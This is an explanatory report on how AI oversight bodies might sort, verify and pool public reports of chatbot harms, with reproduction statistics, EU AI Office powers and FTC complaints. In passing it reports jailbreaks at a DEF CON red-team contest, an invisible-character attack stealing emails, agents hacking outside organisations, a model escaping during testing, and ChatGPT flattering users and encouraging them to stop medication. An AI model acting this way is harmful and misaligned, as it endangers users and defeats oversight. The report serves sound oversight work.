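Suppose 10,000 reports arrive in a year and 50 of them are serious. The first reader flags 90% of the serious reports and 5% of the others for specialists. The reader therefore sends specialists about 543 reports, of which 45 are serious, and rejects the other five serious reports.

This reader is fairly accurate, but only one in 12 of the flagged reports is serious. Specialists may start to think the reader is careless, when the low rate mostly reflects how rare serious reports are. The five serious reports that were missed are even harder to find, because they are among about 9,458 rejected ones.

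A second reader can help or hurt, depending on which reports they read. The table assumes that the second reader is as accurate as the first and that the two make mistakes independently. The figures are averages, so some include fractions of a report.

| Arrangement | Extra reports to read | Sent to specialists | Serious reports caught | Serious reports missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | 0 | 543 | 45 | 5 |
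| Second reader rereads everything rejected | 9,458 | 1,020 | 49.5 | 0.5 |
| Second reader must approve everything flagged | 543 | 65 | 40.5 | 9.5 |
| Second reader audits 500 random rejections | 500 | 568 | 45.2 | 4.8 |

Requiring two people to approve a report cuts the specialists' work by almost 90% but nearly doubles the number of serious reports missed. Rereading every rejected report catches most of the missed ones, but it adds 477 checks by specialists. At $2,000 per check, this costs about $212,000 for each additional serious report found, plus nearly a year of one person's reading time. The extra checks would be worthwhile if catching a serious report typically prevented $1 million of harm.

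A random audit will rarely find a missed report. If 9,458 reports include five serious ones that were missed, a sample of 500 has only about a 24% chance of including any of them. The sample is also too small to measure the first reader's error rate. Even if it contains no mistakes, the 95% upper limit is about 57 missed reports, which is more than the total number of serious reports, so the audit could fail to show whether the reader is good or terrible.

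A body could get more from the same effort by choosing which rejections to reread. If the first reader marks 1,000 rejections as borderline, and four of the five missed reports are in that group, the second reader would find 3.6 of the missed reports on average for about a tenth of the work. Managers could also, with the staff's general agreement, add invented serious reports to the queue and count how many the first reader flags. Managers would learn more about the reader's accuracy from fifty of these than from rereading 500 random rejections.

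Assuming that the two readers make mistakes independently is optimistic. If neither reader understands the subject, both may reject the same report for the same reason, as NHTSA's panel did when it misread the air bag failures. The second reader should therefore have different expertise from the first.

An AI model could reread every rejected report at much lower cost. In MIT's test, several models matched the experts' agreed severity ratings at least as well as the two experts had matched each other, though the experts had not matched closely. Models may also overrate severity. In *One note in three* (2026), a study of errors in AI-written medical notes, a physician regraded a sample of 20 facts and agreed with only three of the seven "critical" ratings that AI graders had given. For a second reader, overrating severity is safer than underrating it, because it leads to unnecessary checks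 instead of missed warnings.

Several AI readers may share a weakness. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) tested three models as judges of harmful actions by AI agents. The models agreed closely, but all three underrated every attack in which a later step made an earlier one worse, so using three would not have caught those cases. People should therefore reread some of the reports that both the first reader and the AI rejected, especially those that describe a long chain of events.

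### Whether known researchers should go first

An oversight body could also rank reports partly by who sent them. Article 22 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give priority to reports of illegal content from "trusted flaggers" working in their area of expertise. National authorities give this status to organisations that are expert, accurate and independent of the platforms. Trusted flaggers must publish a report on their work at least once a year, and the authority can revoke their status if their notices prove unreliable.

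These rules apply to reports sent to platforms, but a public body could adopt similar ones. If one in three flagged reports from known researchers is serious, compared with one in 12 overall, specialists who start with the researchers' reports will find serious problems about four times as fast. Researchers may also be more willing to prepare careful reports if they know someone will read them soon.

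The main objection to checking trusted reporters' reports first is that ordinary users would wait longer, and some might never get an answer. Suppose specialists can check only 500 of the 543 flagged reports. If every report has an equal chance, about 8% go unchecked. If 400 come from trusted reporters and go first, all 43 unchecked reports come from the other 143 people, who now have a 30% chance of going unchecked. Those people include relatives who can see a user getting worse at home, which no research group can. The Wisconsin trooper who explained the Cobalt's air bag failures would not have been on a list of trusted car safety experts. Harry Markopolos, as an individual, would not have qualified under the European rules, which allow only organisations to become trusted flaggers.

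CERT/CC uses reputation more cautiously. It counts a history of poor reports against a reporter's credibility, but the favourable signs on its list are all features of the report itself, such as steps to reproduce the problem. A first-time reporter can therefore be rated as credible as a famous one. Spring and colleagues also advise against treating poor grammar as a sign of a bad report, because many people are not writing in their first language.

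An AI oversight body should rank reports by danger first, so that a stranger's report about someone at risk comes before a professor's report about a minor flaw. Among equally urgent reports, it could put those from people with a good record first, while reserving perhaps half of each day's checks for everyone else. Publishing the typical waiting time for each group would show whether ordinary users were still being treated fairly.

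## How to check whether a report is true

The simplest way for a specialist to check a report about a chatbot is to enter the same prompt and see whether the dangerous answer appears. If it does, the specialist knows that the behaviour is possible. If it doesn't, the specialist has learned very little, because the same prompt can produce different answers.

### Why the same words produce different answers

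A language model writes text one small piece at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next piece, and most chatbots then choose one partly at random. One different word near the start can lead to a different answer. Programmers can often reduce the randomness, but app users usually can't, so a test with less randomness may not match what the reporter saw.

Developers sometimes update their models without announcing it, and an app may keep the same name after an update. Specialists should therefore test soon after a report arrives and record the date and time. Some developers let programmers choose a dated version, which helps if the report names one. If the developer has published the model's weights, the oversight body can download its own copy. It could also ask each leading chatbot the same few hundred questions every week, since a sudden shift in the answers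 would suggest an unannounced update.

Most products also give the model instructions that users never see. For example, the company that built a companion app may tell the model to stay in character and avoid sounding like a doctor. Testing the model without the app would miss the effect of those instructions.

Many chatbots save facts from earlier conversations and use them in later ones. A chatbot that has spent three weeks agreeing with a man about his neighbours may respond quite differently to someone using a new account. With the man's permission, a specialist could test the chatbot through the man's account or recreate the earlier conversations in order.

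Finally, two accounts may have different tools. The attack that uses invisible characters to steal emails works only if the chatbot can open both the web page and the mailbox, which may depend on the user's subscription, country or settings. A screenshot of the reporter's settings page would save the specialist a lot of guessing.

### How many attempts are enough

Suppose a behaviour appears with probability *p* each time someone tries to produce it, and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance of seeing it at least once in *n* attempts is:

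1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If the reported behaviour appears in 2% of attempts, someone who tries once has a 98% chance of missing it. Fifty attempts give a 64% chance of seeing it at least once, and 149 attempts raise that to 95%.

| How often the behaviour appears | Attempts needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 5 |
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 50 | 149 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 |

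The same formula shows how common a behaviour could be if nobody manages to reproduce it. After 100 failed attempts, the 95% upper limit on *p* is about 3% (roughly three divided by the number of attempts). For the chatbot with 10 million medical conversations a day, there could still be up to 300,000 dangerous answers a day.

One failed attempt to reproduce a reported behavior should barely change a specialist's mind, so an office that closes a case after one attempt is relying on what it believed before the test. Suppose the specialist thinks a report has a 50% chance of being true, and that if it is true, the behavior would appear in 2% of attempts. One failed attempt lowers the 50% to 49.5%. A hundred failed attempts lower it to about 12%, and 149 lower it to about 5%.

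Claims about frequent behaviour take much less work to check. The virologist got help towards a weapon in six of ten attempts, which is a small sample, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. Even at 26%, ten more attempts would have a 95% chance of producing such help at least once. If all ten failed, bad luck would be an unlikely explanation, and the specialist should look for an update to the model or a difference in the set-up before deciding that the virologist was wrong. The specialist should stop once the result is clear, because every successful attempt creates more dangerous text.

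These calculations apply only to the conditions tested. If a companion app stops offering a helpline after an hour of conversation, testers could run ten thousand short conversations without seeing the failure. The reviewer should therefore record "not reproduced in 149 attempts", along with the test conditions, instead of "false".

Reporters can make a failure seem more common than it is, often without meaning to. Ten alarming answers could come from ten attempts or from 10,000, so staff should ask for every attempt, not only the failures. A red-teamer who tries 1,000 different prompts once each will report the ones that worked, including some that worked by luck. Repeating those exact prompts shows how often each one works.

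Suppose a researcher claims that a prompt defeats a safeguard 20% of the time, and the specialist succeeds in three of 50 attempts. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate is roughly 1% to 17%, so the researcher's figure is probably too high, at least for the version the specialist tested. But the three successes show that the flaw is real, so staff should correct the figure and keep the case open.

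### Judging rates at DEF CON

A contest at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024 showed how hard it is to judge claims about rates. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 495 participants spent two days looking for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. They submitted 200 reports and won $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund. The judges represented the model's safety programme and came from the Allen Institute and its partner, the UL Research Institutes. To win, a report had to show that OLMo did not behave as documented.

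In software security, one working attack is enough to prove a vulnerability, so many participants sent a single prompt that had produced a harmful answer. The judges returned most submissions at the first stage of review. They already knew that OLMo sometimes failed, and one more example did not show a systematic problem.

The judges then changed the rules twice in a day. First they offered $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for evidence of a systematic flaw, so that beginners would not give up. Participants responded with many jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards by disguising what the user wants. At the end of the day the judges stopped paying $50 for those. One security engineer found both the original standard and the last change frustrating, but after several conversations with the judges he produced systematic evidence and earned $2,350 in total. McGregor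 and colleagues believe he would not have persisted without the small early payments.

Measuring a failure rate requires deciding which answers count as failures. The contest software gave participants no way to label answers as safe or unsafe, and the automatic scores proved "more confusing than useful". The judges often had to decide for themselves, because whether an answer was harmful could depend on the user's purpose, culture or local law. An oversight body should write down what counts as a failure before it starts counting, because otherwise two specialists could read the same 100 answers and report different rates.

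The software recorded every prompt and answer, so participants could not hide their unsuccessful attempts. But spot checks found several reports whose arguments did not match their data. An oversight body should therefore read at least a sample of the raw answers, even when a report includes a neat table of results.

While reading the reports, the judges also found a problem with the contest itself. Participants expected a separate filter, WildGuard, to block harmful requests to OLMo. Instead, the organisers had set up WildGuard to send requests it detected as harmful back to OLMo with an added instruction to refuse, which OLMo did not always follow. This made jailbreaks easier, and participants could not see why. They could show that the whole product was weak, but not whether the fault lay in the model, the filter or the connection between them.

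The developer's side judged the reports about OLMo and also wrote the published account of them, which is a reason to read that account with some caution. When a policy researcher showed that the model readily gave legal advice, some of it invented, the judges changed the documentation to rule out that use. The warning may help careful users, but it doesn't stop the model from giving the advice. After a developer announces a fix, an oversight body should repeat the test rather than treat a new disclaimer as proof that the behaviour has changed.

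The contest is more than two years old, and today's models are far more capable than OLMo was. The participants also had similar backgrounds, which made their reports easier to judge. McGregor and colleagues expect the general public to send more varied reports that need more specialised judges. However, the distinction between one bad answer and a high failure rate applies to any model.

### What only the developer can supply

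An outsider would need about 300,000 attempts to find a behaviour that appears once in 100,000 conversations, but a developer may be able to find it by searching its logs. The developer can also identify the version that answered a particular user, the hidden instructions, the filter settings and any internal tests that had already revealed the problem.

In the case of the companion app that encouraged a man in Ireland to hurt himself, the oversight body could ask the app's maker and the model's developer for:

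- their copies of the conversation on 9 November
- the model version, hidden instructions and filter settings in use that night
- the results of any tests in conversations lasting more than an hour
- the number of other long conversations in which the helpline message stopped
- a list of changes since that date

Staff should check the companies' answers, since the SEC went wrong partly by accepting what Madoff gave it. They could hold back part of the man's saved conversation and see whether the companies' copies contain it. To check the count of similar conversations, they could ask for a random sample of the logs, with names removed, and look for any that the companies' search missed.

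The AI Office can demand much of this from the providers of general-purpose models. Under *Article 91* of the AI Act, it can request the technical documents the Act requires and any other information it needs to assess whether the provider is complying. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A provider's lawyers may reply, but the provider remains responsible for what they write. The article doesn't require a formal complaint first, so a good report from an academic could be enough to prompt a request.

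If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can test the model itself under the European Commission's *Article 92*. It can also test a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. In both cases it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. Before asking for access, the Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about internal tests and safeguards.

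The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the AI Office request the same access that the provider's own employees have to the model's weights, its source code and the computers that run it. The AI Office can set a minimum speed, which matters for tests that need thousands of attempts. It can also make the provider switch off logging of what the testers do, where this is necessary to protect the evaluation. Otherwise, the provider could see which prompts the AI Office was testing and fix only those.

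These articles cover models. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a law adopted in July 2026 added separate powers, including inspections, for the AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly, such as ChatGPT. Checking one report could require both sets of powers, because the hidden instructions are part of the chatbot, while the internal tests may concern the model.

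### The AI Office's first requests

The AI Office's powers over model providers took effect on 2 August 2026. Before then it could deal with them only informally, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. Companies could therefore decide whether to give it access to their models. IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, reported that OpenAI had granted the Commission access to a new model while Anthropic was still under pressure to let EU institutions examine Claude Mythos. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission would make sure it got access, if needed, once the new powers began.

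The first formal requests went out on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their duties under Article 55. In an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission wanted to know:

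- how developers stop people or AI from stealing their models
- how much access they give to outside evaluators
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release

The Commission did not send these questions to every provider, because it had already been in close contact with some of them. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

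The requests came a few weeks after several security incidents at leading developers. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) lists hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. The two companies had already volunteered some documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient, according to a summary of that report in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

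Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it. If the Act doesn't, the developer may be able to refuse to answer questions about the escape.

The question about safety recommendations could be especially useful to outside reporters. Once a developer has told the AI Office how it handles such recommendations, staff can compare its answer with the experience of researchers who wrote to the developer and got no reply.

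Otherwise, these requests are limited evidence of how the AI Office would treat an outsider's report, because they followed incidents that were already public and most of the known questions were about general practices. An official told Tech Policy Press that the AI Office would monitor concerns raised by citizens, but that is a much weaker commitment than checking them.

Developers have good reason to answer. If a provider ignores a request, the Commission can send a second one and then impose a fine, according to Euractiv. Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can do this even if the model breaks no rule. Two rounds of letters take time, so when a report is urgent, staff should test the product themselves while they wait.

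### Bodies without the power to demand answers

California's Office of Emergency Services and the UK AI Security Institute are in a weaker legal position than the AI Office.

| Body | Can it demand the developer's records? | How can it test a model? | What if the developer refuses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European AI Office | Yes, to assess compliance with the AI Act | As an ordinary user, or with access it has demanded | The Commission can impose a fine |
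| California's Office of Emergency Services | SB 53's reporting section gives it no such power | As an ordinary user | It can pass the report to another part of government |
| UK AI Security Institute | No | As an ordinary user, or with deeper access if the developer agrees | It can rely on its own tests |

A company is most likely to withhold records that would embarrass it, so the British institute's voluntary access may fail when it matters most. The institute can still confirm many reports without those records, but it would struggle with reports about rare behaviour or about a version the developer has since replaced.

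In California, the attorney general's lawsuit against OpenAI may force the company to hand over internal records, but the office that receives public reports does not control that process. The office could help by testing a report before sending it to the attorney general, and by including the prompts, the dates and the number of attempts.

### Staff, contractors and shared laboratories

Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament in a reply that the AI Office has more than 140 employees, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, and that most have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (quoted in Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). In late July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the evaluation unit had 36 people. Three days later, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks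 with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. These groups may overlap, so adding the figures would be misleading.

Whether the evaluation unit's 36 people are enough depends mainly on how long each check takes. In the earlier example, 10,000 reports a year produced about 543 for specialists to check. If each person works 220 days a year, the unit would need between seven and eight people at three working days per check, and about 25 at ten days. Those 25 would be roughly two-thirds of the unit, which also has to evaluate the most advanced models for risks that nobody has reported.

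Staff can save time by doing the quickest checks first, as the judges at DEF CON did. A script can put the same prompt to a chatbot 149 times in much less than a day. Only reports that pass this test, or that it can't settle, would need a longer investigation or a letter to the developer.

The mix of skills matters as much as the number of people. A cybersecurity expert can check the report about invisible characters, but probably can't judge whether a chatbot's advice worsened a man's delusions. The DEF CON judges could consult legal specialists on the spot. An oversight body needs similar arrangements with clinicians, virologists and other specialists, and should agree on fees and confidentiality rules before an urgent report arrives.

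Oversight bodies can use contractors to get specialised skills without hiring permanent staff. The European Commission has invited bids for technical help with AI safety, including a separate contract for evaluating agents. But the firms best able to test a leading model may also work for its developer. For experts who evaluate models on its behalf, the Commission must consider shared ownership and any contracts with the developer, or with other providers, over at least the previous 12 months. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly.

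A shared laboratory would suit small oversight bodies that each receive only a few difficult reports. California, New York and Illinois, whose incident definitions match, could share one team of testers, as could the national authorities in Europe. The members would need to agree in advance whose reports go first and who may see confidential material. Each would also need some staff of its own to understand the laboratory's results and decide what to do about them.

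The contest at DEF CON used Inspect, a free framework from the British institute that records prompts, answers and settings in a standard format. An oversight body can rerun a test much more easily if the researcher submits it in that format. But most participants preferred a simple web page because it was less work, so no public body should require a technical format.

### When to act before the check is complete

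An oversight body should take some steps before it knows whether a serious report is true, if they place little burden on the developer. For example, it should ask the developer to preserve its logs, because the evidence could be lost while the body waits. It should have more evidence before taking more burdensome steps.

An oversight body can adapt the threshold for checking a report to decide whether to take a temporary measure during the check. The measure is worthwhile if the probability that the report is true exceeds the measure's cost divided by the harm it would prevent in that time if the report is true. Suppose the check on the virologist's report will take two weeks. If the report is true, there is a one-in-1,000 chance that someone will use the model in that time to cause $100 billion of damage, an expected loss of $100 million. Blocking the model's answers on the dangerous topic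 for two weeks would cost its developer and users $2 million, so it is worthwhile if the report has more than a 2% chance of being true. Withdrawing the whole model might cost $60 million, which would require a probability above 60%.

These figures are invented, and real estimates would be very rough, but the thresholds are so far apart that even rough estimates can help. If a qualified virologist reports six successes in ten attempts, the report is surely more than 2% likely to be true, so the body should ask for the narrow block at once. It should then run its own ten attempts before considering anything more drastic.

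Under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can request measures to reduce a systemic risk after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". In urgent cases, the implementing regulation lets it act sooner by ordering interim measures against a model provider, including keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. The Commission also needs a finding that the provider has broken the Act, but this only has to be prima facie, meaning that the evidence appears sufficient before the provider has fully answered it. Staff who check an urgent report should therefore assess the danger and identify the rule that the provider may have broken.

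Acting early also has risks. A competitor could send a false report to get a rival's product suspended, and a suspension could harm people who depend on it. Before taking any measure that would seriously hurt a developer or its users, the body should normally reproduce the reported behaviour at least once, unless the behaviour could cause catastrophic harm and testing would take too long. It should also set an end date for the measure, perhaps two weeks away, and extend the measure only if the check has produced new evidence by then.

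## How to handle large numbers of reports

An oversight body will file most reports without checking them individually, because they are vague or describe little harm. But many weak reports together can reveal a serious problem that none of them proves alone.

Suppose staff think there is a one-in-1,000 chance that an update has made a companion app dangerous to depressed users. Then someone complains that the app has "gone dark". A complaint this vague might be only twice as likely if the update is dangerous as if it is harmless, so it raises the probability to just 0.2%. Ten such complaints from unconnected people raise it to about 50%, because each one doubles the odds.

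The strength of a large set of reports depends on how many separate observations it contains, which may be far fewer than the number of reports. For example, ten complaints that repeat claims from the same alarming video provide little more evidence than one.

### The ratio that drug regulators use

A patient who has a stroke after taking a new medicine can't tell whether the medicine caused it, and the doctor who reports it may not know either. Medicines regulators therefore pool such reports and look for side effects that come up unusually often with one drug. They often don't know how many people took the drug, so they can't calculate how common a side effect is. Instead, they compare the share of the drug's reports that mention that side effect with the share for all other drugs.

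The proportional reporting ratio makes this comparison using four counts. Here they are for an invented example about AI models.

| | Encouragement of self-harm | Any other problem | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on one model | *a* = 40 | *b* = 960 | 1,000 |
| Reports on all other models | *c* = 60 | *d* = 8,940 | 9,000 |

Ratio = (*a*/(*a*+*b*)) / (*c*/(*c*+*d*))

Encouragement of self-harm makes up 4% of the reports on this model and 0.67% of those on the others, so the ratio is 6. If this model had the same mix of reports as the others, it would have about seven such reports instead of 40.

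The 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 to 9, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If the model had only 75 reports, three of them mentioning self-harm, the ratio would also be 6, but the interval would run from about 2 to 19. In 2001, Stephen Evans and two colleagues proposed a widely used rule that guards against false alarms from small numbers. It flags a drug and a side effect for investigation if there are at least three reports, the ratio is at least 2, and a chi-squared statistic is at least 4. This statistic measures how far the counts are from what chance would produce, and it is about 100 in the example with 40 reports.

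### What the ratio cannot show

The ratio would be 6 whether the 40 reports came from 100,000 users or 100 million, so it does not mean that the model is six times as dangerous.

The ratio also depends on complaints unrelated to safety. If the developer raises its prices and 4,000 customers write in to complain, the 40 reports become 0.8% of the total and the ratio falls to 1.2, although the model has not changed. Staff should remove complaints about billing and service before calculating the ratio.

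News coverage has the opposite effect. A newspaper story about the model might prompt 60 more people to report something that happened to them months ago, raising the ratio to about 14. Those reports may all be true, but they don't show that the problem is growing. Staff should record when each event happened as well as when the report arrived, and calculate the ratio separately for the period before the story.

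A high ratio also does not prove that a product caused the reported harm. A companion app may attract people who are already at risk of hurting themselves, so it could receive many reports of self-harm even if its answers were no worse than a competitor's. Drug regulators need further studies to settle this kind of question. An AI oversight body can test the model's answers, which is much quicker than running a study, but a test cannot show whether those answers caused someone's injury.

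Finally, staff who search widely will find some patterns that are due to chance. With 50 models and 40 types of problem, there are 2,000 pairs to test, so a test with a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 20 false alarms each time staff ran it on all of them. A high ratio is therefore a good reason to check the model, but weak grounds for accusing its developer.

### Aggregated individual reporting

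*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar approach for AI. People report their own experiences with a particular system, an administrator combines the reports over time, and certain results trigger an action. The administrator could be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside organisation such as a government. An outside organisation knows the least about the system and can't change it, but can apply legal or public pressure.

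This proposal differs from most existing databases by linking reports to action. Dai and colleagues contrast two American systems. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint about a bank to that bank, which must respond. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or new law that resulted from analysing these complaints together, although academics have found troubling patterns in them. Staff at VAERS, which collects reports of health problems after vaccination, instead look across reports for problems that occur unusually often with one vaccine, and have discovered several side effects this way.

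An AI oversight body could answer each person who sends a report and also analyse the reports every month. It should decide beforehand what result will make it act. For example, five unconnected reports and a ratio whose confidence interval lies entirely above 2 could require a specialist to test the model within ten days. Without such a rule, a busy office can always put off investigating a pattern that includes no single alarming case.

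Social media sometimes does this by accident. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and users posted examples of it flattering them, endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. But the flattery affected almost everyone and was easy to joke about. Around the same time, people on Reddit were describing relatives who had developed spiritual delusions over weeks of conversation with ChatGPT. Those accounts led to magazine articles but no comparable response from OpenAI. Dai and colleagues suggest this was partly because the problem was harder to fix, and partly because separate personal stories are less persuasive than visible evidence of a pattern.

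### Which users are most affected

A problem can be rare overall but common in one group. Early in the COVID-19 vaccination campaign, doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, but only later analysis of VAERS reports made clear that the extra risk was concentrated in younger men.

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that looks for such groups while reports are still arriving, by comparing a group's share of the reports with its share of the users. If teenagers are 10% of an app's users but send 17.5% of the reports, they are over-represented by a factor of 1.75.

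Teenagers might simply complain more readily. To allow for this, staff have to assume a limit on how much more often teenagers report each harmful event than the average user does. The group's true risk, relative to the average, is then at least:

over-representation / highest plausible difference in reporting

If teenagers report at most 1.25 times as readily as the average user, their risk is at least 1.4 times the average. If they might report 1.75 times as readily, their risk may be no higher than average. The estimate depends heavily on how readily teenagers report, which can't be determined from the reports alone.

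The method also allows repeated checking. Someone who runs an ordinary significance test every week will eventually get a false alarm even if nothing is wrong, whereas this test limits the chance of ever raising one. On data about vaccines and mortgage decisions, it found groups already known to suffer more harm, using a fraction of the data others had needed. This is encouraging, but the researchers chose cases where they knew the answer.

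An oversight body would also need to know who uses each product. The developer may be the only one with that information, so a body without the power to demand it may not be able to run the test.

### A trial in a hospital system

Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, tried part of this approach in a large US hospital system. An AI scribe listens to a medical consultation and drafts the doctor's notes. The researchers collected the comments doctors typed into one scribe's app between June 2024 and October 2025, and used software to group them by meaning.

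The 470 doctors used the scribe in 50,123 consultations and left 467 comments, fewer than one per hundred consultations. After the researchers removed 77 comments unrelated to safety, the largest group was 72 comments about medication errors, such as misspelled drug names and wrong doses. This finding is useful because it gives the hospital a specific problem to check.

The next-largest group, with 67 comments, was about sleep medicine. Most of these appear to come from one sleep specialist who commented often, so they don't show that the scribe is especially bad at sleep medicine. Only 55 doctors left comments, and the most active one left 151, almost a third of the total. An oversight body should therefore count the people who report a problem as well as the reports.

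The other 415 doctors, who sent no comments, may still have found errors, since a doctor can correct a note without telling anyone. *One note in three*, an audit of three other deployments of AI scribes, found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of notes. The products and settings may differ, and the audit's figure ranged from 28% to 97% depending on the standard applied. But even 28% is so far above the comment rate, which was below 1%, that a lack of comments shouldn't reassure anyone. Reports can reveal that a type of error exists, but measuring how common it is requires an audit of randomly chosen cases.

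### Complaints to the FTC about ChatGPT

The FTC had a small set of reports about a serious problem. *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’* describes a year of complaints to the FTC about ChatGPT, which the technology news site Gizmodo obtained through a freedom of information request. There were 93 complaints, at a time when ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users. Many were about ordinary matters, such as subscriptions that were hard to cancel and fake ChatGPT websites.

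Four of the eight complaints that Gizmodo printed describe delusions or a loss of contact with reality. In March 2025 a mother in Utah reported that ChatGPT was telling her delusional son that he should not take his prescribed medication and that his parents were dangerous. She could not find a phone number for OpenAI. In April a user in Virginia described weeks of conversations about murder investigations and assassination threats, followed by more than 24 hours without sleep. A user in Washington State reported that ChatGPT had told them for nearly an hour that they were not hallucinating, then reversed itself. The fourth complaint, from Louisiana, alleged weeks of induced delusion but gave few details.

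Nobody has confirmed these accounts, and Gizmodo could not check them because the FTC removed personal details before releasing them. They would also be hard to use in a reporting ratio, because there are only four and the people affected may be too ill to complain. But four similar accounts from four states were enough to justify testing how ChatGPT responded to delusional users in long conversations.

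The public learned of the complaints from journalists, not from the FTC. A later request produced about 200 complaints against several AI companies, according to FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools*. An FTC spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency uses complaints to help target its investigations, but did not say whether it was using these complaints to investigate any AI service.

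In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions. The orders were part of a study with no specific law-enforcement purpose. The study focused on children and teenagers, although the eight complaints Gizmodo printed came mainly from adults. Such studies often take years to produce a public report, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025).

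A year later, the FTC confirmed that it had opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) discussed the investigation alongside recent cases in which AI agents had exceeded their instructions and hacked other websites. The investigation is therefore poor evidence that the complaints about delusions led to action.

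State attorneys general also took up the problem. Their letter, on the Iowa Attorney General's website, lists hospitalisations for psychosis and other "delusional spirals" linked to chatbots. In October 2026, 19 months after the mother in Utah wrote to the FTC, eight states sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice and exposed vulnerable users to harmful conversations (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

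### Why police could not rank CyberTipline reports

One person could have read the FTC's 93 complaints in about two days. The CyberTipline, the main American channel for reporting online child sexual exploitation, received 21.3 million reports in 2025, according to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs it. Most come from online platforms, and NCMEC passes them to the police.

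*The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn et al., 2024), a Stanford study, draws on interviews with people at platforms, at NCMEC and in law enforcement. The police were overwhelmed, but the more basic problem was that they could not tell which reports to investigate first. An officer might have two reports, each about a person who had uploaded one illegal image. One could lead nowhere and the other to a child the uploader was abusing, but nothing in the reports would show the officer which was which.

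Grossman and colleagues give several reasons. Many platforms left out important facts about the suspect or the file. NCMEC had struggled to upgrade its technology quickly enough to help police link and rank reports. And if a platform did not state that an employee had viewed a file, NCMEC might not be legally allowed to open it, and the police might need a warrant.

The reports lacked the facts needed to rank them, so a better ranking formula would not have solved this. An AI oversight body should not accept automated reports in bulk from a company until the two have agreed what the reports will contain.

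Pfefferkorn (2024), in *Marking Progress in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*, described several improvements in the months after the study. But missing detail soon became a problem again on a much larger scale. NCMEC counted these reports connected to generative AI:

| Year | Reports |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 4,700 |
| 2024 | 67,000 |
| 2025 | 1.5 million |

Amazon's AI division sent 1.1 million of the reports in 2025, and NCMEC found nothing in them that anyone could act on. An NCMEC official told Bloomberg that without knowing where the material came from, her staff could not trace it or try to get it removed, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). Amazon replied that it did not have those details because of how it had obtained the data. It had warned NCMEC of this in 2024, when it set up the reporting channel, according to Engadget's *Amazon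 discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*.

Amazon's reports also made the statistics misleading. Amazon had found existing images by scanning its training data for matches with a database of known material. Stanford CIS, a centre at Stanford Law School, points out that none of the 380,000 reports Amazon sent in the first half of 2025 concerned an AI-generated image. Yet many people would take the jump from 67,000 reports in 2024 to 1.5 million in 2025 to mean that criminals were using AI to make far more abuse images. Without Amazon's reports, the 2025 total is about 400,000, which is six times the 2024 figure instead of 22 times.

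One company distorted the national figures, much as one sleep specialist distorted the hospital's. An oversight body should publish its totals with and without its largest reporters, and treat each bulk submission as one report with many attachments.

### Machine-written bug reports

Software projects have had to deal with reports that take almost no effort to write but a lot of effort to check. One example is curl, a free data-transfer program that billions of devices use. In 2019, the project began paying people who found security flaws in it. Some people began asking AI models to find flaws and submitting the results unchecked. The reports looked professional but often described flaws that did not exist.

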